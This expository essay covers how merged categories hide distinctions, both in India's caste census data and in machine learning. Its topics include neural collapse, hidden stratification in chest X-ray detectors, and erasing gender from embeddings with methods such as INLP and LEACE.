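After many demands for a full count, the cabinet agreed in 2011 to ask about caste in a separate household survey, the Socio-Economic and Caste Census. It cost 48.9 billion rupees, according to the Ministry of Rural Development's *Raw Caste Census and SECC 2011* (2022). The government published the economic results, along with the numbers of Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe households, and used them to choose recipients for anti-poverty programmes. It never published the results for other castes.

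Enumerators had written down whatever people told them, and nobody had prepared a list of castes to match the answers against. They recorded 4,673,034 distinct names, according to a government statement of July 2015 reproduced in Business Standard's *States/UTs asked to rectify more than 1.45 crore errors*. These included castes and sub-castes, but also surnames, clans and different spellings of the same word. The 1931 census had listed 4,147 castes, ThePrint's *Centre rules out caste-based census in 2021* reports, although that smaller number partly reflects how colonial officials chose to group people.

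Telangana Today's *Centre told SC SECC caste data was unreliable due to flaws* (2026) describes the fullest official account of what went wrong, an affidavit that the government gave the Supreme Court in September 2021. Enumerators in Kerala spelt "Mappilas", the name of a Muslim community, in 40 ways, which were recorded as 40 castes. Some enumerators entered numbers or symbols, or an "X" where a household refused to answer. In Maharashtra, a state of 103 million people, the file listed 428,677 castes, while the official lists of Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and OBCs there had 494 entries in total. The government conceded that a drop-down menu of castes would have been ideal.

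The Maharashtra comparison makes the data look somewhat worse than they were. The 494 entries leave out every caste that has no claim to reserved places, and one entry can cover several names. More than 99% of the recorded castes had fewer than 100 members. Even if each of these had 99, they would account for about 42 million people, so well over half the state's population must have been recorded either under one of the remaining names, of which there were fewer than 4,300, or as "no caste". Experts could have worked through a few thousand names. The cabinet decided to set up a committee for this under the economist Arvind Panagariya, but The Wire reported that it named no other members and the committee never met. The survey failed both because of how enumerators recorded the answers and because the government never sorted them.

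Maharashtra wanted the data because it had reserved 27% of seats in local councils for OBCs. The Supreme Court had ruled that a state must study how disadvantaged these groups are in its local bodies before reserving seats, and set the share accordingly. The state asked the Court to order the central government to hand over the raw figures. Its lawyers pointed out that officials had once told parliament that 98.87% of the entries on caste and religion were free of error. The government replied that this figure either was a mistake or referred to something else. Both claims could be true in a sense, since an enumerator can record an answer accurately even if nobody can tell which caste it refers to.

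In *The State of Maharashtra versus Union of India & Ors* (2021), the Court refused the request because it could not order the use of data that the government called unusable. It also told the state to open the OBC seats to all candidates until it met the test. The state therefore could not justify any reserved OBC seats with data that officials had spent years collecting. In 2022 a state commission estimated that OBCs made up 37% of Maharashtra's population, partly by guessing caste from surnames on the electoral roll, and the Court allowed the reserved seats to return. Surnames are a weak proxy for OBC status, since "Pawar" and "Powar" sound alike but only "Powar" was on the OBC list.

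### Recording a caste and being able to count it

Correcting the spelling is only part of the work, as an invented example shows. Suppose an enumerator in southern India records the castes of 100 people as Kapu (35), Balija (30), Telaga (23) and Balaja (12), and a researcher wants to know which caste is the largest.

| How the office groups the answers | Totals | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Kapu 35, Balija 30, Telaga 23, Balaja 12 | Kapu |
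| Balija and Balaja merged | Balija 42, Kapu 35, Telaga 23 | Balija |
| Kapu and Telaga also merged | Kapu/Telaga 58, Balija 42 | Kapu/Telaga |

Software can merge Balija with Balaja by comparing the spellings, but this doesn't help with Kapu and Telaga. Whether those two are one caste depends on which Kapus the enumerator met, because several groups use the name. Different castes can also share a name. The Bhandaris of coastal Maharashtra traditionally tapped palm trees for toddy, while the Bhandaris of Odisha are a caste of barbers. An analyst can't tell them apart in a file that records only "Bhandari" unless it also shows where the family comes from.

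The 2011 file holds most of the information, but nobody can use it without a list that assigns each caste name in each area to a group. People disagree about these assignments, sometimes because reserved places depend on them. A future government could still sort the 2011 answers, but it could not recover the castes of people who were not asked in the 1961 or 1991 census.

### The question for 2027

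As late as September 2021, the government opposed counting OBCs in the census, telling the Supreme Court that the attempt might distort the population count itself (Ojha, 2021, *Collection Of OBC Information In Census 2021 Not Feasible*). The pandemic delayed the 2021 census, and on 30 April 2025 a cabinet committee led by Prime Minister Narendra Modi decided to include caste in the postponed count.

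Question 10 of the 40 published in August 2026 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". The 2011 census asked only about the first two. People who belong to neither now state their caste or sub-caste, and the enumerator writes it down as given. The census has no question on whether a person is OBC, so officials will have to work that out by comparing each answer with the central and state lists. For some people, the caste name won't be enough. Several states class Scheduled Caste converts to Christianity as OBC, and officials could identify them by combining the answers on caste and religion. Some states also include orphans and destitute children, whom officials can't identify from a caste name.

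Enumeration ran from 1 to 30 September 2026 in Ladakh and the snow-bound parts of three Himalayan regions, and the rest of the country follows in 2027, according to the schedule in The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026).

Critics expect the failure of 2011 to happen again. In July, Baudh's *Census 2027 will count caste* (2026) predicted that the count, which was revived to make OBCs visible, would produce unusable data and leave them invisible. After the questions appeared, Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party asked why the government had not given enumerators a list of castes for each state, as Bihar and Telangana did in their own caste surveys (Bhardwaj, *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*, 2026). Bihar's list had just over 200 castes, and the state published a count for each in 2023.

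J. K. Bajaj, a member of the Rohini commission, made the most detailed criticism in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*. Defenders of the design said that the census software would hold caste lists for each state and district, and that AI could clean up the answers later. Bajaj replied that enumerators must still write exactly what they hear, in the local script. He said that no AI model can correct the resulting errors, and that census officials have no legal authority to merge recorded entries.

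Bajaj is probably too pessimistic about spelling. The census office has long done similar work on language. In 2011 people gave 19,569 names for their mother tongues, and linguists reduced these to 1,369. This also makes it doubtful that officials are never allowed to combine open answers. But the linguists had decades of earlier classifications to work from, and nobody gains a reserved job by speaking one dialect instead of another. AI could easily match 40 spellings of "Mappila", but even with a better model, a public authority would have to decide whether two groups of Kapus should count as one caste.

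The official response has mostly been about who gets to choose the format. The government had argued earlier, in the Maharashtra case, that courts can't tell it how to run a census. Judges took much the same view in two 2026 rulings, neither of which establishes that the answers will be usable. In September the Madras High Court dismissed a request to include an OBC category, calling it a policy decision, as Sajeev (2026) reports in *Policy Decision*. In late October the Supreme Court did the same with a request for a drop-down menu of OBC castes, and passed the petition to the census commissioner to consider (The New Indian Express' *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027* (2026)).

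There is still a reasonable case for an open question, because someone whose caste is missing from a menu has to choose "other" or a wrong entry, and the true answer is then lost for good. A menu limited to OBC castes would also leave out everyone else. The former chief statistician Pronab Sen told Ranjan (2026), for *Census 2027*, that he would avoid caste names and offer only SC, ST, OBC and "others". That would be easy to tabulate, and sample surveys already do it, but it could not show which OBC castes receive most of the benefits. A menu of known castes with a line for any others would keep more of the advantages of both menus and open questions. Under any design, the census office should follow Chandramouli's advice to settle and test its rules for coding and doubtful answers before enumeration begins.

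Another dispute is about whether people will answer honestly. In October the Supreme Court asked the government how it would identify people who falsely claim to belong to a reserved group, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks caste verification SOP under Census* (2026). A census answer does not entitle anyone to a reserved place, which requires a caste certificate. But a caste that appears larger can demand more, so its leaders have a reason to encourage false answers, and a tidy list of castes would not prevent this.

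### Brazil's colour question

Brazil's census also dropped a category and brought it back. It asked about colour in 1940, 1950 and 1960, but the military government left the question out in 1970. Officials doubted that the answers were reliable, and the regime promoted the idea that Brazil was a "racial democracy" with little discrimination. Without the question, researchers couldn't use the census to check that idea. After researchers and Black activists objected, the statistics office restored the question in 1980.

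In 1976 the same office tried an open question in a national household survey. People described their colour in more than 130 ways, but about 95% of them used one of a handful of terms. The survey also asked everyone to choose from four fixed terms: white, black, brown and yellow. Analysts could therefore see which fixed term people chose if they called themselves, for example, *morena*, a popular word that can mean anything from brunette to dark-skinned. India's 2011 survey recorded only the open answer for most castes, so its analysts can't make this comparison.

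## Image classifiers trained on merged labels

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures under a fixed list of labels. When its developers put two groups under one label, the training pictures still show how the groups differ. But training changes the network's activations, and by the end they may no longer differ between the groups. Much of the research on this uses pictures of animals and vehicles, because researchers can train a network on broad labels and then test whether it still distinguishes finer categories whose labels they held back.

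### Neural collapse

Developers usually go on training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens during this late phase to the activations in the last layer, just before the network chooses a label. They trained networks of three designs on seven standard image collections and found the same pattern across them, which they named neural collapse. The activations for images with the same label gather around one point, the average for that label. The averages themselves spread out evenly: each lies at the same distance from their common centre, and any two form the same angle there. With C labels, the cosine of that angle approaches

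−1/(C − 1),

which is the widest spread that C evenly spaced points can have. For five labels the cosine is −1/4, an angle of about 104 degrees.

If training collapses all examples with the same label to a single point in the last layer, no probe on that layer can separate two groups that share a label. Groups with their own labels stay apart, but the distances between them no longer reflect how similar they are. Cats, for example, end up as far from dogs as from trucks. Representational similarity analysis would then have no differences in distance to compare.

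Papyan and colleagues presented collapse as a benefit because, as it progressed, their networks became more accurate on new images and harder to fool with small disturbances. That view is reasonable if the labels cover every distinction anyone will need from the network.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which for a standard classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits this number into two parts:

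loss on fine labels = loss on broad labels + loss within each broad label

Suppose a network assigns a picture of a beaver a 90% chance of showing an aquatic mammal and, given that it does, a 50% chance of showing a beaver. Its probability for "beaver" is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its loss on the fine label is about 0.80. Of this, 0.11 comes from the broad label and 0.69 from the choice between beavers and other aquatic mammals. Training only on "aquatic mammal" removes the 0.69, so the loss would still be 0.11 even if the network learned to separate beavers from dolphins perfectly.

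Late in training, the loss for each image falls a little further as its activations approach the position that most favours its label. That position depends on the final layer's weights and is the same for beavers and dolphins, so reducing the loss tends to bring their activations together. The missing reward for separating them would not explain this by itself. In the usual mathematical accounts of collapse, each image's activations can move anywhere, so the content of the images plays no part. A real network has to compute its activations from the pixels, which differ between beavers and dolphins, so the two groups may stay apart.

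### Subclasses learned and then lost

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, grouped under 20 broad labels of five classes each. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on the broad labels alone. At different stages of training, they measured how well a linear probe on the network's embeddings predicted the 100 fine classes. Accuracy on the fine classes rose for about the first 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% for some classes, and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the broad labels kept rising. A developer who tracked only the broad labels would have missed the drop in accuracy on the fine classes.

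Their network used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes the rest apart. This directly penalizes differences between images that share a label, so the network can lose the distinctions between subclasses, which researchers call class collapse. In a related comparison, a network trained this way finished with 26.1% accuracy on the fine classes. A classifier that always got the broad label right and guessed among the five classes under it would score 20%, so the network had kept only a little information about the subclasses.

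To explain the fall, Xue, Joshi and colleagues analysed a simplified network that only multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant. In their example, the labels are "dog" and "cat", and some animals of each kind are fluffy. One direction in the input separates dogs from cats, and another separates fluffy animals from the others. They proved that any such network with the lowest possible loss gives all the training dogs the same representation, but new dogs may still get different ones. When the input has far more dimensions than there are training images, the weights can use accidental details of each training photograph to cancel out the dog's fluffiness. A new photograph lacks those details, so the fluffiness shows in the output, and a linear probe can detect it almost perfectly.

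Many sets of weights therefore reach the same lowest loss, and some of them keep the subclass. The smallest set, measured by the sum of the squared weights, does not. For that set, they proved in the simplest case that

W v₂ = 0,

which means that making an animal more or less fluffy has no effect on its representation, and no linear probe can do better than guessing. The loss alone doesn't decide whether the subclass survives. What matters is which of the equally good solutions the training procedure reaches.

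Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It tends to find simple solutions, and Xue, Joshi and colleagues suggest that this tendency is why their networks stopped distinguishing the subclasses. They proved that gradient descent can learn a subclass early in training, but they showed only by experiment that the network later stops representing it. Two years later, *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) still described the mechanism as not fully understood.

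Ordinary classifiers also behave differently on training images and new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran confirmed that activations collapse on training images but found that they did not collapse in the same way on test images. An auditor checking whether a network still distinguishes two groups should therefore probe it on images it was not trained on.

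In their 2023 experiments, Xue, Joshi and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. They added a second term to the loss that pulls together the network's representations of two altered copies of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs, whatever their labels. This encourages the network to learn features that distinguish individual images, including the ones that separate subclasses. Accuracy on the fine classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%, although the network still received only the 20 broad labels.

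### Fine structure in collapsed representations

A paper from the same year seems to show the opposite. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) used CIFAR-10, a similar ten-class dataset, and merged the classes in pairs without regard to meaning, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, cars with frogs, and cats with ships. They trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its activations collapsed by the usual measures. They then split each label's activations into two clusters, without using the original labels, and trained a linear probe to predict the clusters. The probe put more than 93% of the test images in the correct original class, about as many as an ordinary network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

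Both findings can hold because the standard measure of collapse compares the variation within labels to the variation between them. If the five labels lie very far apart, the distance between airplanes and dogs can look negligible next to the distance between either of them and a truck. But a linear probe can give a small difference a large weight, so it will separate the airplanes from the dogs however close together they are, as long as they form tidy clusters. However, Yang and colleagues set the program to look for two groups under each label. An overseer who doesn't know that a label contains several groups would have to discover this first.

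The choice of classes to merge probably explains much of the difference from the CIFAR-100 result. A network has to detect both wings and fur to recognize "airplane or dog", and those features still separate the two. Images of beavers and dolphins share water, smooth outlines and dark colours, so a network can recognize both animals from the same features. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on the 20 official labels of CIFAR-100. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from the two-wheelers. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

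Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older family. Its strength also varied with the learning rate and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. They also proved that a small network trained on artificial data develops separate representations for two clusters with the same label. This is consistent with the theorem about W v₂, because their proof describes the network after a limited number of training steps, while the theorem describes the smallest weights among all those with the lowest loss.

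Groups of people who share a label usually resemble each other more than airplanes resemble dogs. So the results on natural labels are probably a better guide than the 93% figure for the categories that overseers care about.

### Why earlier layers keep more

Much of what the last layer loses is still present a little earlier in the network. In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) added a few layers, called a projection head, to the end of a ResNet-18 and trained it on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100. They fitted separate linear probes for the broad and fine labels to the activations before and after the head. They did this for both contrastive training and standard training on the labels.

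| Training | Broad labels, before head | Broad labels, after head | Fine labels, before head | Fine labels, after head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 55.2% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 25.7% |
| Standard | 53.1% | 53.2% | 33.7% | 29.7% |

The head made little difference to the score on the broad labels but lowered the score on the fine ones by more than ten percentage points under contrastive training and by four under standard training. The table also helps explain why the two 2023 papers, which used different kinds of training, disagree. At the end of the network, the fine-label score was only four points higher under standard training than under contrastive training, so the kind of training seems to matter less than how similar the merged classes are.

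Xue, Gan and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network in which each layer outputs zero for any signal below a threshold. The loss depends only on the second layer's output. If that output varies with the subclass, training weakens the subclass signal in both layers. Once the signal falls below the second layer's threshold, it no longer affects the output, so minimizing the loss no longer weakens it and it remains in the first layer. They prove that the subclass feature disappears from the output while its strength in the first layer stays above a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that nothing else shrinks the weights. Strong weight decay would keep weakening the first layer until the subclass disappeared there too.

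A probe on the last layer can miss a subgroup that the network still represents in earlier layers. An auditor should test several layers before concluding that a category is absent. Developers who reuse a network for a new task can discard its final layers and build on the earlier ones.

### Larger networks and language models

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested broad labels at a larger scale. They trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, using between 2 and 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with about 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Networks trained on only eight classes matched human judgments more closely than networks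 trained on all 1,000, and the result held for three larger designs, including a vision transformer. In one version, the researchers defined the eight classes by hand by combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor.

Merging labels can make a network's sense of similarity more like a person's while making the network worse at telling similar things apart. People judge a gorilla to be more like a dog than like an engine, and a network trained on a few broad classes also groups animals together, away from machines. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether their networks could separate subclasses, and they acknowledge that fine-grained recognition needs more than a handful of broad distinctions. They also used whichever layer agreed best with people, so their results may describe layers that keep most of the differences between subclasses. Networks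 trained on classes based on brightness and contrast matched people poorly.

Language models train on much finer labels, since each label is the next token, one of tens of thousands. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), Abrahao sorted tokens into ten broad groups and measured how the activations varied in 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Differences between the groups accounted for only 4% to 12% of the variation in 13 of the models. Most of the rest came from the same token appearing in different contexts. To predict that "cup" is more likely than "bucket" after "she poured the tea into the", a model has to keep information that separates members of the same group. Abrahao proved that, for groups of two tokens, the activations within the group must be at least a certain distance apart, and that this minimum grows the more the context affects which member comes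 next.

This study examined groups of words, so it doesn't establish that a language model distinguishes any particular groups of people. It does suggest that neural collapse poorly predicts what happens when a model learns from ordinary text. The risk of losing distinctions between groups is greater when developers train a model on a short list of labels, as they often do in medicine.

### Chest drains and hidden stratification

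A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In a collection of X-rays, the label "pneumothorax" covers both patients who already have a drain and patients who are still untreated.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a detector trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present and scored the detector on each group:

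| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Among the images the detector flagged, 90% of those with a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with only 60% of those without one. About 80% of the cases in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients, much as a merged "Asian or Pacific Islander" figure mostly reflected Asian Americans.

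Untreated patients matter most because the detector is supposed to find them. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A hospital or regulator that relied on the overall score could approve a detector that works best on patients who have already been treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where a label contains unmarked groups that differ in ways that matter. They also found it in a hip fracture detector that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Another network, trained to tell normal X-rays of limbs from abnormal ones, had an AUROC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images of degenerative joint disease. Classifiers tend to do badly on groups that are rare, have subtle visible signs, have many labeling mistakes, or lack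 a clue that usually accompanies the label.

Unlike in the experiments with beavers and dolphins, the network in the chest-drain case kept the two groups at least partly apart. When the team clustered the last-layer activations of the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. A drain is easy to see and predicts the label well, so training rewarded the network for detecting it. The merged label caused harm by encouraging this shortcut and hiding its effect in an average. A probe for drains would have shown that the network represented the category, but only separate scores for the two groups revealed that it did worse on images without drains.

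Newer models have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, which can describe far more than a single label. Five of the six detected pneumothorax better in images with chest drains. The sixth did no better than guessing on pneumothorax in another dataset, so it had little detection ability for a drain to improve.

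Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, fitted linear probes to eight large image models, six of them trained on medical images, and examined how well they detected small pneumothoraces. The probes on the two best models detected 96.7% and 95.6% of cases with a drain present, but the probes on all eight did no better than guessing when there was no drain. Retraining the whole model raised detection of cases without a drain to 72.0% for the best model.

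The probes may be partly responsible for this failure. In the data, 74% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, against 11% of those without one, so a rule that checked only for a drain would be right 81% of the time. Training on such data favors a probe that uses the drain, even if the model also represents the trapped air. Training the probe only on images without drains would be a fairer test of what the model represents. But another result suggests that the models had difficulty with the air itself. When Li, Dapamede and colleagues had the models outline a small pneumothorax instead of just reporting it, all of them did poorly, with or without a drain.

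*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) traced where the shortcut appears in one of the models that Sourget and colleagues tested. Probes on the first 13 blocks of the network gave every group of patients a similarly low probability of pneumothorax. In later blocks the groups diverged, and patients without pneumothorax received higher probabilities if they had a drain. The network thus came to rely on drains, a misleading cue that helps predict the label, in its late layers, which are also where collapse removes distinctions that don't help predict it.

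To measure the problem, a hospital needs to label which test images show a drain, but it doesn't have to relabel its much larger training set. Someone still has to think of checking for drains. Clustering can suggest groups that nobody has listed, though it failed on the X-rays of limbs, where implants were about equally common in both clusters. It will also fail if the groups have merged in the layer the analyst examines. Methods that train a network to do well on its worst group usually need group labels, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, and the failures that matter to doctors don't always correspond to the information that hospitals record.

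## Removing gender and other attributes from embeddings

Training can unintentionally erase a distinction, as it did with beavers and dolphins. Developers have also tried to erase distinctions on purpose, most often gender, from embeddings that other programs reuse, usually for fairness or privacy. A program can't treat men and women differently if its input doesn't reveal anyone's gender. Researchers use the same edits to test whether a model relies on a category. Both uses require an edit that removes all information about the category and little else.

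### A gender direction in word vectors

A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Differences between lists can represent relations between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to" by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that this arithmetic also produced the analogy in their title when applied to a widely used embedding trained on Google News articles, which has 300 numbers per word.

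To locate gender, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word from the other in each pair, and computed the single direction that accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They called this the gender direction, g. For every word w that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they then removed the part that lay along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

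and rescaled the result to length 1. They left gender in words that have it by definition, such as "queen". A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" was equally far from both.

The edit worked well by their measures. American crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. The embedding had completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" and now gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point. Bolukbasi and colleagues also considered the objection that the embedding merely reflects society, and that society needs to change instead. They replied that software built on the embedding could amplify the stereotypes, for example by ranking a male student's web page above an identical one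 with a woman's name.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information remained after the edit. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from before the edit and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9%, down from 98.3% before the edit. The classifier was even more accurate, at 96.5%, on vectors from a rival method, which trained a new embedding designed to confine gender to one removable number.

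The edit failed because it changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but hardly changed the relations among neutral words. "Nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations. In their embedding, for example, "receptionist" was much nearer to "softball" than to "football". But they had measured the edit's success mainly along the gender direction g.

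Gonen and Goldberg tested only the most strongly gendered words, and their classifier recovered the words' former gender associations, not any person's gender. But the result still matters for people, because a program that screens résumés could learn to mark down a few female-associated words and extend this to others, even if none of them is closer to "she" than to "he".

### Iterative nullspace projection

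If g is only one of many traces of gender, a researcher can let a classifier find the others. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear probe to predict gender and then removed the direction that the probe used. For a probe with weights w, the edit is

x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

After this edit, w · x′ = 0 for every embedding, so this probe gives everyone the same score. They then trained a new probe on the edited embeddings, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. They called the method iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, because the vectors that a probe maps to zero form its nullspace.

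On another embedding, GloVe, a linear probe's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of the procedure. Choosing directions by training probes also worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the differences between ten gendered word pairs left it at 80.7%.

A small neural network still recovered the gender association of 85.0% of the words. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because they had tried to stop only linear probes. Oddly, the kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors. An auditor who had tried only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that the vectors no longer contained gender information.

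In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction of the difference between the two groups' averages. This stopped linear probes about as well as Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds had, and fewer words changed their nearest neighbours. The result undermined the conclusion, which Ravfogel and colleagues had inferred from the many rounds, that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

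### LEACE and equal group means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one step can be enough. They proved that embeddings have linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe predicts the group better than a constant guess, exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. They scored predictions with a convex loss, such as the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimize.

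Suppose first that every group has the same mean embedding. A linear probe gives an embedding x the score b + w · x, so its average score for a group with mean μ is b + w · μ, which is the same for every group. For a convex loss, the loss at the average score is at most the average of the losses at the individual scores, so replacing each person's score with their group's average can't make the probe worse. Since that average is the same for everyone, a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

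Now suppose that two groups have different means, μ₀ and μ₁, and that a share p of the examples belongs to group 1. The best constant guess gives everyone probability p of belonging to that group. If the probe's weights start at zero, the slope of the average logarithmic loss is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which isn't zero. A small step of the weights towards μ₁ − μ₀ therefore lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

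Two groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose group A lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way ends with zero weights and gives every point a 50% chance of belonging to A. But a nonlinear classifier can easily learn to separate the groups, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every member of A and −1 for every member of B.

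The example also shows a limit of the definition. Even when no linear probe has a lower convex loss than the constant guess, one can still be more accurate than guessing. Here, the linear rule that labels a point A only if its coordinates add up to more than 1 gets three of the four points right.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while moving the embeddings as little as possible:

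r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the embeddings. The calculation runs from right to left:

1. Subtract μ from the embedding.
2. Multiply by W, which stretches and rotates the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
3. Use P to keep only the part that lies along directions correlated with the category. For two groups this is a single direction.
4. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes the stretching.
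5. Subtract the result from the original embedding.

For two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − t(x)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where t(x) is a linear score whose average is exactly 1 higher in group 1 than in group 0. The edit slides each embedding along the line joining the two means, and on average it moves the groups towards each other by the distance that separated them. Of all edits of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that equalize the means, it has the smallest average squared change.

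LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing.

LEACE does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can do so without damaging the embedding, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. Other researchers had built nonlinear erasers, but an eraser designed against one family of classifiers did not reliably stop classifiers from another.

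### Gender within a profession

Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on short online biographies. A classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT's embedding of the biography. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession it predicted correctly, combined over all professions. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing most of the reduction even though gender was still linearly guarded.

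Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out that this can happen because guardedness holds over a whole dataset, so gender may still be readable among nurses alone. The four points above are an example. If the first coordinate is the profession, with nurses at 1 and surgeons at −1, then every nurse in group A has second coordinate 1 and every nurse in group B has −1. No linear probe trained on all four points separates the groups, but one trained only on the nurses separates them perfectly. To counter this, Ravfogel and colleagues had trained each probe on a single, randomly chosen profession. In their test on the biographies, this about halved the gap for BERT, from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

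He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the problem is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are associated. Their example is a hospital that shares embeddings of X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, but wants to hide which patients have a chest drain, because a drain reveals past treatment. In their collection of 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88% of patients with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

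Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 for patients who have one and 0 for those who don't, whether or not they have a drain. This score is useful and reveals nothing about the drain beyond the diagnosis. But it averages 0.88 among patients with a drain and 0.11 among the rest, and LEACE requires the two averages to be equal. One way to satisfy it is to subtract 0.77 from every patient with a drain:

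| Average score | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.23 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.77 | 0 |

Both columns now average 0.11, as LEACE requires. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a low score now indicates a drain. The score also distinguishes pneumothorax less well, because a treated pneumothorax now scores only 0.23 above a patient with neither condition, down from 1. Avoiding any such difference within a diagnosis would require removing the linear signal for pneumothorax altogether.

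A stronger eraser would not solve this. Suppose an embedding carries information about the diagnosis but is completely independent of the drain, so that even a nonlinear classifier can learn nothing about the drain from the embedding alone. He and colleagues also proved that anyone who knows the diagnosis can still learn something about the drain from such an embedding.

### What attackers recovered from faces and X-rays

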